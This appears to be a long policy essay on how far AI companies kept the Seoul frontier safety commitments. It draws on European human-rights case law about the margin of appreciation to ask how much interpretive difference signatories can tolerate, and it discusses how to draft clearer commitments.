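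Six or eight of the twenty signatories failed to honour the commitment, depending on what counts as a framework. The two doubtful cases are IBM's governance summary and Samsung's on-device framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight failures, which matches METR's list only if IBM and Samsung are among them. Whether those two companies complied depends on how one reads the phrase "focused on severe risks". IBM has the weaker case, because a general account of governance does not have that focus on any ordinary reading.

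The number of companies with a published framework stayed at twelve during 2025. METR still listed twelve in December, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also assessed twelve. There is less evidence for 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, found that Mistral and Z.ai (the current name of Zhipu AI) had no framework, almost sixteen months after the deadline. For the other four companies without one, the latest evidence is METR's December list. The best estimate for late 2026 is therefore twelve, though the number could be as high as sixteen if all four have published frameworks since then.

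The published frameworks keep changing, so any score for a framework needs to include the version number. By November 2026, METR had listed nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026.

Publishing a document is also only part of what the companies promised. METR's December comparison looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
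| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability measures | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

Only six companies cover all nine of METR's categories: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The categories don't come from the Seoul text, so a company that lacks one has not necessarily breached its commitments. For instance, it may set thresholds in terms of risk instead of capability.

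Cohere's framework has four of the nine. Part of the reason is that Cohere understood the promise differently. Its vice-president of research, Sara Hooker, told the Paris summit that its response centred on privacy, security, data and "multilingual impact", while others focused on "maybe more sci fi, long-term risks" (Hersey, 2025, *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*). The framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. These could count as severe risks, since the Seoul text does not list which risks are severe. But every signatory also promised to halt development or deployment if it could not keep risks below its thresholds, and METR found no conditions for halting either in Cohere's framework. A different view of which risks are severe does not explain that omission.

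Other observers judged compliance more harshly than the count of twelve suggests. Nine days after the summit opened, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that most of the original sixteen companies had not kept every part of the promise. It named both Meta, which had published on time, and Mistral, which had not published at all. These shortcomings are quite different, and a headline that groups them hides the fact that Meta had at least given the public something to examine. At the summit, the policy researcher Lisa Soder complained of language such as "we may decide" to share information with governments. That wording lets a company follow its framework without ever telling a government anything.

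### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies, seven of which signed the Seoul commitments. The other two, DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed the separate Chinese commitments. Staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five companies answered. A panel of seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in each area, judging them against fixed standards rather than against one another. Panellists graded only the areas they knew and could choose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

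| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Signed at Seoul | Published framework | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | No | No | No |
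| xAI | F (0.65) | D | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No | No | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Yes | No | No |

The scale runs up to 4.3, which is an A+. The institute gives OpenAI a C+ in its text but a C in its table. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below 2.3, the value of a C+.

These grades do not measure compliance. Mistral and Z.ai broke the same Seoul promise, but Z.ai scored higher on safety frameworks, partly because reviewers credited it for having a dedicated safety team. The institute adds that Z.ai's rating largely reflects Chinese regulation rather than the company's own leadership.

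The panel complained that companies rarely put numbers on their thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. The Seoul text calls for thresholds that someone can check, but they need not be numerical. A company may honestly believe that a careful description is enough, so much of this criticism reflects a different reading of the commitment. One reviewer made a more specific complaint, that Meta's framework leaves "thresholds undisclosed". If that is right, the problem is missing disclosure. The panel also gave xAI's framework a D, even though METR noted that xAI relies on quantitative benchmarks far more than most companies do.

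Reviewers criticised OpenAI because its leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind for a lack of clear authority over safety decisions. They also objected that Meta's board has no power over deployment. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised internal structures for managing risk, but they did not promise a body that can overrule the chief executive. OpenAI can fairly say that its advisory group is such a structure. The reviewers asked for more than OpenAI had promised, which may be good advice but does not show a breach. xAI would be in a worse position if the reviewers are right that it has no defined decision-making authority and no advisory or oversight body.

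xAI is the hardest company to classify. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded its framework as "substantially implemented", on the strength of xAI's own survey answers. The same exercise had OpenAI's implementation as still in progress, so the company that claimed more for itself received the better label. METR counted xAI that December among the companies with conditions for halting deployment. By the following summer the institute's reviewers were calling its thresholds "effectively non-binding", and the institute found no procedure that connected a breach of them to a decision about deployment.

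xAI may have changed its framework in between, or METR and the panel may have had different ideas of what counts as a condition. xAI also left the 2026 survey unanswered, which it had not done since the first edition. Some of its fall from a D to an F may therefore reflect silence and not worse conduct.

The panel also marked companies down for weakening earlier pledges to pause, but there the commitment itself had changed.

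### How far to trust the grades

The institute accepts that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to take companies' official reports as true. It did not try to assess the security of model weights, because companies rarely disclose enough. Reviewers also differed in how they graded whistleblowing at companies that had published almost nothing. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted in the companies' favour that nobody had reported any retaliation. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how often the seven reviewers agreed, although they roughly can for the White House study.

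The institute is also an advocate. Its indicators include whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and whether the company answered the institute's own survey. No company promised to do either of these things, at Seoul or to the White House. The panel is independent of the companies and includes well-known academics such as Stuart Russell, but it also includes the founder of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

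The choice of areas matters more than these two indicators. One of the six areas is "existential safety", meaning plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute says leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address it, and no company scored above a D+ there. Without that area, Anthropic's overall score would rise from 2.66 to roughly 2.9, a B-, and OpenAI's from 2.28 to between 2.4 and 2.5. The order at the top would stay the same, so the ranking probably depends less on the choice of areas than the grades do. The reviewers' written comments on particular frameworks are more useful than the ranking or the grades, because readers can check them against the documents.

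### The companies' side

Companies can reasonably argue that flexible wording let more of them join. Each Seoul signatory could choose its own thresholds, and companies as different as Nvidia, Naver and Cohere signed. Cohere might well have refused a text that covered only bioweapons and loss of control. But wide membership is worth less if the new members do not carry out the commitments. Of the four companies that joined in February 2025, Magic and Nvidia each published a framework, and METR found none from MiniMax or 01.AI.

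The White House commitments don't fit the argument very well. Eight companies signed the September 2023 version, which committed weaker developers to more than the July version did because it covered a company's best new model even if that model was behind the frontier. So some companies will sign a text that commits them to more, though perhaps only when it is as vague in other respects as this one was.

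Published frameworks have also improved. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, and the December 2025 edition covered twelve. Google DeepMind has since added manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company to its framework. Meta now gives more detail on how it identifies risks. Critics could make most of the complaints above only because the companies had published something specific enough to criticise. Mistral has published nothing, so it has avoided that kind of scrutiny.

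It is less clear that the voluntary promises caused the improvement. The Future of Life Institute noted that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so the law probably caused much of it. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty with the White House commitments, because public information rarely shows whether a company did anything it would not have done anyway.

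Voluntary texts also burden the companies that take them seriously. Peter Sarlin, co-founder of the AI company Silo AI, told the Paris summit that they add complexity for developers, even if they help to bridge the gap between practice and legislation.

In September 2026, six large developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a four-point plan for independent audits and stronger internal controls, as reported by Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have now agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company with no auditor on 1 January will clearly have missed the deadline,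 but the six could easily disagree about whether an auditor that a company chooses and pays is independent enough.

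## How to decide how much difference to allow

Some differences in interpretation are harmless, and signatories that fight over all of them will have less patience for the dangerous ones. The six companies that agreed to hire outside auditors could probably define "independent" slightly differently without making anyone less safe. But at some point a definition becomes so loose that the audit is worthless, and that point is hard to identify.

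The European Court of Human Rights has worked on this problem for about half a century. It applies one text, the European Convention on Human Rights, to 46 states with different laws, religions and politics. The Court calls the freedom it leaves them in applying this shared standard the "margin of appreciation". A state that stays within its margin is complying with the Convention, not committing a breach that the Court excuses.

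### Handyside and the Sunday Times

The classic statement of the doctrine is in the European Court of Human Rights' 1976 decision in the *Handyside* case. Richard Handyside had published a British edition of a Danish handbook for schoolchildren, which included a section on sex. The police seized hundreds of copies, and the English courts convicted him under the obscenity laws and ordered the books destroyed. Before the European Court, he relied on Article 10 of the Convention, which protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society" for certain aims, such as protecting morals.

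The book circulated freely in most of the other member states, and nobody had prosecuted it in Northern Ireland. If "necessary" means the same thing everywhere, it is hard to see how destroying a book could be necessary in London but not in Belfast or Copenhagen. The British government wanted the Court to check only that the English judges had acted reasonably and in good faith. Some members of the European Commission of Human Rights, which screened cases at the time, wanted the Court to examine the book and decide for itself.

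The Court did neither of these. It reasoned in four steps:

1. European states have no uniform conception of morals, and views on the subject change over time.
2. National authorities have "direct and continuous contact with the vital forces of their countries", so they are usually better placed than an international judge to say what morals require there.
3. They therefore make the first assessment of whether a restriction meets a "pressing social need".
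4. The Court gives the final ruling. It asks whether the restriction is proportionate to its aim and whether the state's reasons are "relevant and sufficient".

The Court found Britain's reasons sufficient and held, by thirteen votes to one, that there was no breach. The book was for readers as young as twelve and cost only thirty pence, and the Court accepted that some passages could have encouraged children to do things that would harm them. Other states had tolerated the book, but this did not count against Britain, because Article 10 permits restrictions without requiring them.

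Britain lost on Article 10 three years later, in the European Court of Human Rights' *Sunday Times case* (1979). The newspaper had planned an article about thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, while families were still negotiating with the company that had sold it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, banned the article to protect the authority of the courts, another aim for which Article 10 allows restrictions.

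The British government again relied on its margin. But the Court called the authority of the judiciary a "far more objective notion" than morals, and found fairly substantial common ground on it in the law and practice of European states. It therefore supervised Britain more closely. It also said that a state could act carefully and in good faith and still break the Convention. The draft article was moderate in tone and gave some of the company's side, and Parliament and the press had already discussed the affair at length. The English courts had also lifted the ban in 1976 while some claims were still open, so the Court questioned whether the ban had ever been necessary. The Spectator (1979) reported the vote as eleven to nine against Britain.

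Both cases depended on the phrase "necessary in a democratic society", so the wording alone did not determine the margin. The cases differed in the aim of each restriction and in how far states already agreed about that aim.

### What widens or narrows the margin

How much difference to allow depends first on the right at stake. In *A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights said that the margin of appreciation is usually narrow when a case concerns a particularly important part of someone's existence or identity, and wider when states disagree about how important an interest is or how best to protect it, especially on sensitive moral questions. McGoldrick (2016) adds in *A Defence of the Margin of Appreciation* that states generally get a wide margin on economic and social policy, but a much narrower one when a restriction falls on a group that has historically suffered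 discrimination.

Hungary, for example, barred everyone under partial guardianship from voting. States usually have a wide margin over voting rules, but the Court applied strict scrutiny because the ban treated people with intellectual or mental disabilities as a single class. McGoldrick also notes many cases in which the Court granted a wide margin and found that the state had exceeded even that.

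**Agreement among states.** The Irish case shows that the second factor is harder to apply than it seems. Irish law at the time allowed abortion only when the woman's life was at risk. Three women who had travelled abroad for abortions complained to the Court. The first two had sought abortions for health or well-being reasons. The Court counted about 30 European states where both could have had an abortion on request, and about 40 where the first woman could have had one on health and well-being grounds. Only three states had stricter laws than Ireland.

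The Court called this a consensus but said it did not decisively narrow Ireland's margin, because European states did not agree on when life begins. It reasoned that since a state had latitude on that question, it also had latitude in balancing the interests of the foetus against those of the woman. The Court also gave weight to Ireland's long public debate and to women's freedom to travel abroad for an abortion, and it ruled against the first two applicants.

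Six judges dissented on this point. In their opinion, reproduced on the legal database Lexploria, they wrote that the majority had conflated the question of when life begins, on which states disagreed, with the question of how to weigh the competing rights, on which states largely agreed. A judge who accepted Ireland's broad margin objected, in an opinion also on Lexploria, that the Court had found a consensus without asking whether it was relevant to the margin at issue.

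Whoever frames the question can therefore decide whether a consensus exists. McGoldrick gives the example of a Turkish university that banned headscarves. European states had no common view on religious symbols in education, but almost all of them let adult women wear religious clothing at university. The Court asked the broader question and found no consensus. De Londras and Dzehtsiarou write in *Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights* that scholars have condemned and praised the use of consensus in almost equal measure.

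The third woman won because Ireland had never set up a procedure for deciding who qualified for an abortion. She had a rare cancer and feared that pregnancy would bring it back, so she might have qualified, but she and her doctor risked prison if they guessed wrong. ICLRS's *December 2010* (2010) records the result as a violation of the right to private life. Ireland could choose a strict rule, but it had to give women a way to find out whether they qualified under it.

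**The quality of the decision.** This third factor decided the European Court of Human Rights case *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013). British law banned political advertising on television and radio by campaign groups as well as parties. Animal Defenders wanted to broadcast an advertisement about the treatment of primates. It accepted that a ban was necessary before elections, but argued that a permanent ban on groups like itself was too broad.

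The government replied that rich groups could otherwise buy influence at any time of year, that parties could hide behind campaign groups, and that a regulator judging advertisements one by one would face constant accusations of bias. Animal Defenders could still use other media.

The Court upheld the ban by nine votes to eight. Voorhoof (2013), in *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom*, calls the judgment controversial because it departed from the approach of earlier cases on political advertising. According to McGoldrick, all the judges agreed that the state's margin of appreciation was narrow because the ban restricted speech on matters of public interest. It helped Britain that Parliament and the British courts had examined the ban in detail and considered the alternatives. By contrast, nothing showed that Hungary's legislature had ever weighed the competing interests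 in its voting ban.

Process is useful evidence, but a legislature can debate a bad rule at length and still pass it. Animal Defenders also objected that the political parties in Parliament received free airtime and so benefited from keeping everyone else off the air. According to one of the dissenting opinions (on Lexploria), looking at the choices behind a general rule may be useful, but the Court should keep to the concrete case as far as possible.

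Judges developed the doctrine, and states later endorsed it. Protocol 15, an amendment that came into force in August 2021, added the margin of appreciation to the Convention's preamble. The amendment partly reflected British complaints that the Court interfered too much. But the new text makes the margin subject to the Court's supervision, so it does not let states decide for themselves what the Convention requires.

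### The case against the doctrine, and for it

Eyal Benvenisti, an international lawyer, argued in 1999 that the doctrine undermines universal standards. If human rights are the same for everyone, a court should not let their content vary between countries. Benvenisti was particularly worried about minorities, who may lose every vote, whereas a national majority can usually protect its interests through elections. According to Dothan (2019), in *The Three Traditional Approaches to Treaty Interpretation*, Benvenisti concluded that the Court should allow no margin on minority rights that national courts fail to guarantee. Dothan reaches a similar view from the usual reason for deferring to a state, which is that it represents its people. A court should stop deferring when there is good reason to think the state does not represent them.

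The legal philosopher George Letsas distinguishes two ways the European Court of Human Rights uses the phrase "margin of appreciation". Sometimes the Court means the balance between individual freedom and the interests of society, and sometimes it means its own restraint towards national authorities. The phrase adds little in the first use, because the proportionality test already strikes that balance. A judge who finds a measure proportionate then adds that it falls within the margin. Letsas also objects to the search for consensus among states. Rights exist partly to protect people from what most others want, so he thinks counting how many states agree is an odd way to find out what rights require.

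The UN Human Rights Committee has rejected the margin of appreciation doctrine. The Committee is a group of independent experts that monitors a global treaty with rights much like those in the European Convention, though its conclusions do not legally bind states. It referred to a "margin of discretion" in a 1982 case about public morals in Finland, but never again. In a later Finnish case about minority rights, it said it would judge a state's freedom to allow economic development by the treaty's obligations, not by a margin of appreciation. It has since said the same about freedom of expression.

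This can lead the European Court and the Committee to opposite results, as it did over French rules on religious dress. In 2008 the Court rejected a complaint from Shingara Mann Singh, a Sikh who had to remove his turban for his driving licence photograph, because the details of identity checks fell within France's margin. Mann Singh then went to the Committee about his passport photograph, and won in 2013. The Committee said that France had not explained why a turban he wore all the time, and which left his face clearly visible, made him harder to identify. The two bodies also disagreed about a French law against conspicuous religious symbols in schools. The Court dismissed pupils' complaints in 2009, while the Committee found a violation four years later because France had expelled a Sikh boy without showing that his head covering posed any threat.

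McGoldrick, who describes these cases, thinks the Committee should adopt the doctrine. States have the main responsibility for protecting rights, national institutions usually know local conditions better, and elected legislatures have a legitimacy that international judges lack. Human rights treaties also set minimum standards and do not try to make every country's law the same. These arguments apply at least as strongly to the Committee's treaty, which had 168 parties when McGoldrick wrote, compared with 47 for the European Convention. States may also ignore a body that disregards what they will accept. France had done nothing to carry out the Committee's recommendations in the photograph and school cases.

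McGoldrick is persuasive on the school law, where France was responding to the combined effect of many pupils and could hardly prove that one boy was a threat. The Committee has a stronger case on the photographs, where it asked France for a reason and received a poor one. The European Court could also have asked for a reason without giving up the doctrine, because it has required "relevant and sufficient" reasons since *Handyside*.

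In 2005 Yuval Shany, another international lawyer, proposed extending the doctrine to international courts in general. On this view, an open-ended rule creates what Dothan, citing Shany, calls a "zone of legality", within which a state may choose its own way to comply. The court should respect that choice because national authorities often know more and answer to voters. This version fits AI commitments best because it does not depend on anything special about human rights, though it is still a doctrine for courts.

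### What changes when there is no court

*The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, a Council of Europe guide to how the two treaties apply to AI, expects the European Court of Human Rights to apply existing rights to AI, as it already has to facial recognition. The guide confirms that states may have a margin of appreciation, meaning some latitude in how they apply those rights. It also cites a 2008 judgment against Britain, which had kept the DNA and fingerprints of people who had not been convicted of any crime. The Court treated being ahead of other states as a reason for closer scrutiny, saying that a state claiming a pioneering role in a new technology "bears special responsibility" for striking the right balance.

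Neither the Seoul commitments nor the Paris declaration has a court, so a company that says its reading falls within an acceptable margin is judging its own case. The complaint about Parliament in *Animal Defenders* applies with more force to a company, which may lose money if it sets a stricter threshold. The Court could at least examine Parliament's reasons and overrule it.

The argument from democracy also fails for companies, because voters cannot remove OpenAI's board. The argument from knowledge partly holds, because OpenAI knows more about its own models than any outsider and so has a fair claim to some latitude in how it tests them. It has a much weaker claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, since that is not a technical question.

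Governments are elected only by their own citizens, and McGoldrick concedes that the case for deferring to a state is weaker when its actions affect people abroad, who cannot hold it to account. The same concern applies to frontier models, which can affect people in every country at once.

Without a final ruling, signatories cannot use the doctrine to determine who has broken a promise, but it can still help them decide which differences to challenge.

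### A test for tolerable difference

Four questions follow from the doctrine, though only the last two are the courts' own.

1. **Does the harm cross borders?** This is an extension. It takes McGoldrick's concession about people abroad and turns it into a starting point.
2. **Can anyone reverse the harm?** This is also an extension. The nearest thing in the case law is the importance of the right at stake. Duration came up in the photograph cases too, where the European Court noted that Mann Singh had to remove his turban only occasionally, and the Committee said that the interference was continuing.
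3. **How far has practice converged?** The courts ask this about states. Asking it about companies is an extension. In either case the answer has to concern the exact point in dispute, or the confusion in the Irish case will return.
4. **Has the signatory given reasons?** The courts ask this too. The reasons should be public, should deal with the obvious alternatives, and should come with a procedure that works. The third Irish applicant won because that procedure was missing.

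The first two answers set the amount of latitude, and the others show whether a signatory has stayed within it:

| The harm | Latitude | What to ask of a signatory with an unusual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Stays local and is reversible | Wide | Published reasons |
| Crosses borders or is irreversible | Moderate | Reasons that answer the objections of those affected, and a good explanation for departing from common practice |
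| Crosses borders and is irreversible | Narrow | The same level of protection as the others, by whatever method |

The bottom row departs from the approach of the European Court, which usually widens the margin when there is no consensus. That made sense in *Handyside*, because readers in Denmark lost nothing when Britain destroyed its copies. But if ten companies offer equally capable models and nine of the models refuse to help make a pathogen, an attacker can still use the tenth. When the loosest interpretation determines the risk for everyone, disagreement is a reason to allow less latitude.

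### Content rules

Suppose Germany and the United States both sign a text promising that AI will respect freedom of expression and not cause serious harm. German law punishes Holocaust denial, while the US Constitution generally protects it. Germany reads the text as allowing a rule that chatbots must refuse to produce such material, but the United States thinks this rule breaks the promise.

The effects stay mostly within Germany if companies apply the rule only to users there. They cross borders if a company uses one filter worldwide because that is cheaper, and other signatories could reasonably object. A legislature can repeal the rule and a company can switch off the filter, so most of the harm from a mistake can be undone. Countries have not converged on a common practice, and both governments can point to laws and court rulings that explain their positions. The two governments should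 probably let this difference stand, much as the Court let Britain's difference stand in *Handyside*.

China's chatbot standards, which treat some accounts of Taiwan's democratisation as a safety risk, are a harder case. The answers to the first three questions are much the same as for Germany, so a careless assessor would accept these standards too.

The fourth question should prevent that. The reasons have to be sufficient for the kind of speech at stake, and the European Court gives states little room to restrict political speech. Benvenisti's objection also applies, because minorities such as the Uyghurs have no realistic way to change the standards through elections or courts. The European Convention does not bind China, so this is only an analogy, but a signatory that accepts the German rule does not have to accept the Chinese one. Human rights law is also a better basis for challenging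 the Chinese rule than an AI safety text, which was probably not written with that complaint in mind.

### Biological-weapons safeguards

A good test here is the hypothetical model that helps a biology graduate grow a known pathogen, but no more than a free rival model does. It would cross OpenAI's threshold, which uses a fixed 2021 baseline, but probably not Meta's.

An engineered disease would spread across borders, and the deaths it caused would be irreversible. A company also cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them. Nearly every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, so practice has converged on the aim about as far as it ever does. Companies have not converged on the baseline for measuring added risk. A court might therefore find no consensus and allow a wide margin if it asked how a company should measure that risk. It would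 allow almost no margin if it asked instead whether a company may help someone to make a biological weapon.

The test puts this dispute in the bottom row. Companies may test a model differently and use different safeguards, such as filtering its answers, restricting who can use it, or removing dangerous material from its training data. But they should not reach opposite conclusions about whether the same model needs safeguards, and here OpenAI and Meta probably would.

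A serious argument for Meta's reading is that if a free model already gives the same help, safeguards on a second one may inconvenience biologists without stopping an attacker. This argument is sufficient only if the free model really is as useful, and Meta would need to publish evidence that it is. Meta's reading also creates a risk that the baseline will rise every year, even if no single company makes a large change, because each company could cite the last release to justify its own. OpenAI's fixed date of 2021 avoids this problem but will look more artificial as the years pass.

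Anthropic's threshold for known weapons has no stated baseline, so other signatories cannot tell whether the company's reading differs from theirs. They should ask for a baseline before arguing about whether the reading is acceptable.

A signatory faced with a demand for a common reading may walk away or, like France, carry on as before. That risk is a reason to limit such demands to the few matters in the bottom row. It is a weak reason to drop them there, since a signatory that stays in but reads the promise loosely leaves everyone exposed to the same disease.

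## How to word a commitment before signature

The Seoul commitments did not specify what to compare a model with when judging how dangerous it is, so OpenAI and Meta could reach opposite answers about the same pathogen model. The drafters could have written "compared with the tools available in 2021", but some companies might then have refused to sign, and the baseline would seem more outdated every year.

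Drafters have to choose between exact and open wording in almost every clause. Exact wording means the same thing to every signatory, but fewer may accept it and it can become outdated quickly. Open wording lasts longer and attracts more signatories, but they can each interpret it differently.

The numbers in a commitment go out of date fastest. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate in Anthropic's example of normal progress. In three years, a company could train a model as capable as today's 10^25 model with about 3.7 × 10^23 calculations (10^25 / 27), far below the threshold. The European Commission can change the threshold, but a voluntary text usually gives nobody that power.

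The Council of Europe chose open wording for its AI convention. A committee that studied the options in 2020 thought detailed rules might be premature and rigid ones could hold back innovation. It also expected states to be more willing to join a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and leaves the details to them. The convention's 21 signatures give some support to that prediction, though only the EU has ratified it. The EU code of practice is much more detailed and also has 21 full signatories, but those companies get an easier way to prove that they comply with the law. Parties may be more willing to accept exact wording when signing brings such a benefit.

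### Agreeing on the action but not the reasons

People who disagree about fundamentals can still agree on a specific action without agreeing on the reasons for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. One of his examples is the protection of endangered species. One person values nature for its own sake, another thinks ecosystems depend on these species, and a third hopes that an obscure plant will yield a medicine, but all of them can support the same law.

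Companies can also agree on an AI commitment for different reasons. For example, they might each promise to give an outside tester 20 working days with a new frontier model before release. One company might sign because it fears biological weapons, another because it worries about biased answers, and a third because it wants to reassure its insurers. They don't need to persuade each other, because they have all promised the same 20 days.

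Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. Some people who try to influence that policy work on present harms such as algorithmic bias, and others on the long-term risks of much more capable systems. Stix and Maas feared that policymakers would treat a divided field as a set of rival interest groups. They suggested that both camps could support the same policies for their own reasons. For instance, one camp may worry that criminals will misuse published AI research now, and the other that open publication will be dangerous once systems are more advanced. Both could ask researchers to consider misuse before they publish.

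Stix and Maas recommend this approach when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon. They accept that it is a stopgap, and that a hasty agreement can cut off a debate that would have produced a better policy. It can also be brittle, because nobody has worked out the agreement's limits. Suppose a company uses its new model internally for six months, to write its own software, before selling it. A signatory worried about biased answers to customers would say the company has not released the model yet. One worried about losing control of AI would say internal use is when testing matters. Each now interprets "release" according to the reasons they had agreed to set aside.

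The agreement also has to commit signatories to a specific action, such as introducing a certification scheme with named safety tests. A promise to develop AI responsibly doesn't do that. Stix and Maas call this kind of vague agreement the worst of both worlds, since people stop arguing about principles and get no policy in return.

### Leaving the action unsettled on purpose

In constructive ambiguity, parties who know they disagree about what to do choose words that hide the disagreement. A well-known example is UN Security Council Resolution 242, which followed the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. The English text calls on Israel to withdraw its forces "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", with no "the" or "all" before "territories". Israel took this to mean some of the territories, while Arab states took it to mean all of them, which fits the French version more easily. The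 Council adopted the resolution unanimously. Egypt and Israel later used it as a shared starting point for their 1979 peace treaty, but governments still dispute what it requires elsewhere.

In the testing example, suppose one company will accept no more than two days of testing while the others want 20. The drafters write "adequate access" instead, and everyone signs because each company can carry on as it had planned.

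Before signature, drafters can check whether the signatories interpret a commitment the same way by asking each one what it will do with its next model. If the answers match, the signatories don't need to disclose their reasons. If the answers differ and all the signatories know it, the ambiguity is deliberate. It is worse if their plans differ and nobody asks, because they will discover the dispute only when one accuses another of cheating.

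Deliberate ambiguity can be worth accepting when signing brings something else of value, such as regular meetings, and nobody has to act on the ambiguous words for a while. It also helps if someone has the authority to settle their meaning later. "Adequate access" is hard to leave unsettled because a signatory may have to apply it to a model it releases next month. Such wording would also be a poor choice for dangers that cross borders and cannot be reversed, since an attacker can use whichever model had the least testing. For those dangers, it is usually better to have a smaller group of signatories who agree on the action, even if their reasons differ.

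### Drafting tools

Drafters can use several tools to make a clause more exact without fixing every detail in advance. The AI convention uses most of them, and its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) explains the drafters' choices.

The most obvious tool is a definition. The convention takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD so that states applying several texts can use the same meaning. States may add detail to the definition in their own law, as long as they don't narrow its scope. In the testing promise, "release" needs a definition more than "AI" does, because signatories are more likely to disagree about what "release" means.

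A list of examples leaves more room for interpretation than a definition. The convention covers activities "within the lifecycle" of AI systems but doesn't name them. Its explanatory report gives eight examples, from planning and design to retirement, and the drafters left the list open because the relevant activities may change with the technology. An open list settles the easy cases, but it would help readers more if it also included a borderline case and one the clause doesn't cover.

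An explanatory report can hold this kind of detail so that the main text stays short. The Council of Europe adopted the practice in the 1960s, after it rejected a proposal to publish states' negotiating positions. The AI convention's report states that it is not an authoritative interpretation, so a party may disagree with it, though lawyers will still consult it. Such a report can also cause confusion. This one calls the duty to protect human rights an "obligation of result", which could be read to mean that a state is in breach whenever someone suffers harm. The usual test in human rights law is whether the state took reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

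Drafters can also scale duties to a signatory's role or to the level of risk. The convention scales them to risk by requiring measures "graduated and differentiated" according to how severe and how likely the harm is. The White House commitments hardly scaled duties, so companies with nothing to watermark received full scores for watermarking. A testing commitment could require companies that train frontier models to give outside testers access, and companies that build products on other people's models to choose ones that an outsider has tested.

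Review dates make exact numbers easier to accept because signatories know they will get a chance to change them. The commitment should also specify what happens if a review ends without agreement. If the number then lapses, a signatory that dislikes it can get rid of it by blocking the talks. Keeping the old number in force until signatories agree on a new one removes that incentive.

The last tool is a set procedure for answering questions about what a commitment means. The convention lets its Conference of the Parties make recommendations on interpretation. Drafters can do something similar in a voluntary text by specifying who may ask a question, who answers it and which reading applies until it is answered.

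With these tools, the testing promise might read:

> Each signatory that trains frontier models will give an outside tester at least 20 working days with each new model before release. "Release" includes use by the signatory's own staff for any purpose except testing. Signatories will review the 20-day period by 1 December 2027, and it will remain in force until they agree on another. Any signatory may send a question about this clause to the secretariat, which will publish an answer within 30 days. Until it does, the reading that gives the tester more time applies.

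This version still doesn't specify what makes a tester an outsider or how much of the model the tester can see. The company that would accept only two days also won't sign it. The drafters have to decide whether that company's signature is worth giving up 18 days of testing at every other company.

### Interpretative declarations and reservations

A state that dislikes a treaty's wording, or fears that others will misread it, can attach a statement when it joins. It can use an interpretative declaration to explain how it understands a term, or a reservation to try to exclude or change a provision's effect on it.

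The Vienna Convention has rules on reservations, but a report for the International Law Commission points out that it does not mention interpretative declarations. The Commission, a UN body of legal experts, covered both reservations and declarations in a guide it adopted in 2011. The Centre for International Law's *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011) is an unofficial copy of the full text. Alain Pellet, who led the work for nearly 18 years, explains in *The ILC Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* that the Commission chose to produce a guide instead of draft articles for a new convention.

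| | Reservation | Interpretative declaration |
|---|---|---|
| What the state is trying to do | Exclude or change the effect of a provision for itself | Clarify what a provision means |
| When it can do so | On signing or joining; later only if no other contracting party objects | At any time, unless the treaty sets a time |
| What silence from others means | Acceptance, usually after 12 months | Nothing; approval needs more than silence |
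| Effect on the state's duties | Can change them towards parties that accept it | None, but readers may consider it when they interpret the treaty |

The legal effect a state intends determines whether its statement is a reservation or an interpretative declaration. The statement's title is only an indication. Suppose a treaty requires "independent testing" of frontier models. A state that says it understands "independent" to include publicly funded laboratories has made an interpretative declaration. A state that says it understands the duty not to apply to models built for its health service has made a reservation, even if it calls the statement an "understanding". A state has also made a reservation if it promises to use its own certification scheme instead, which it considers equivalent.

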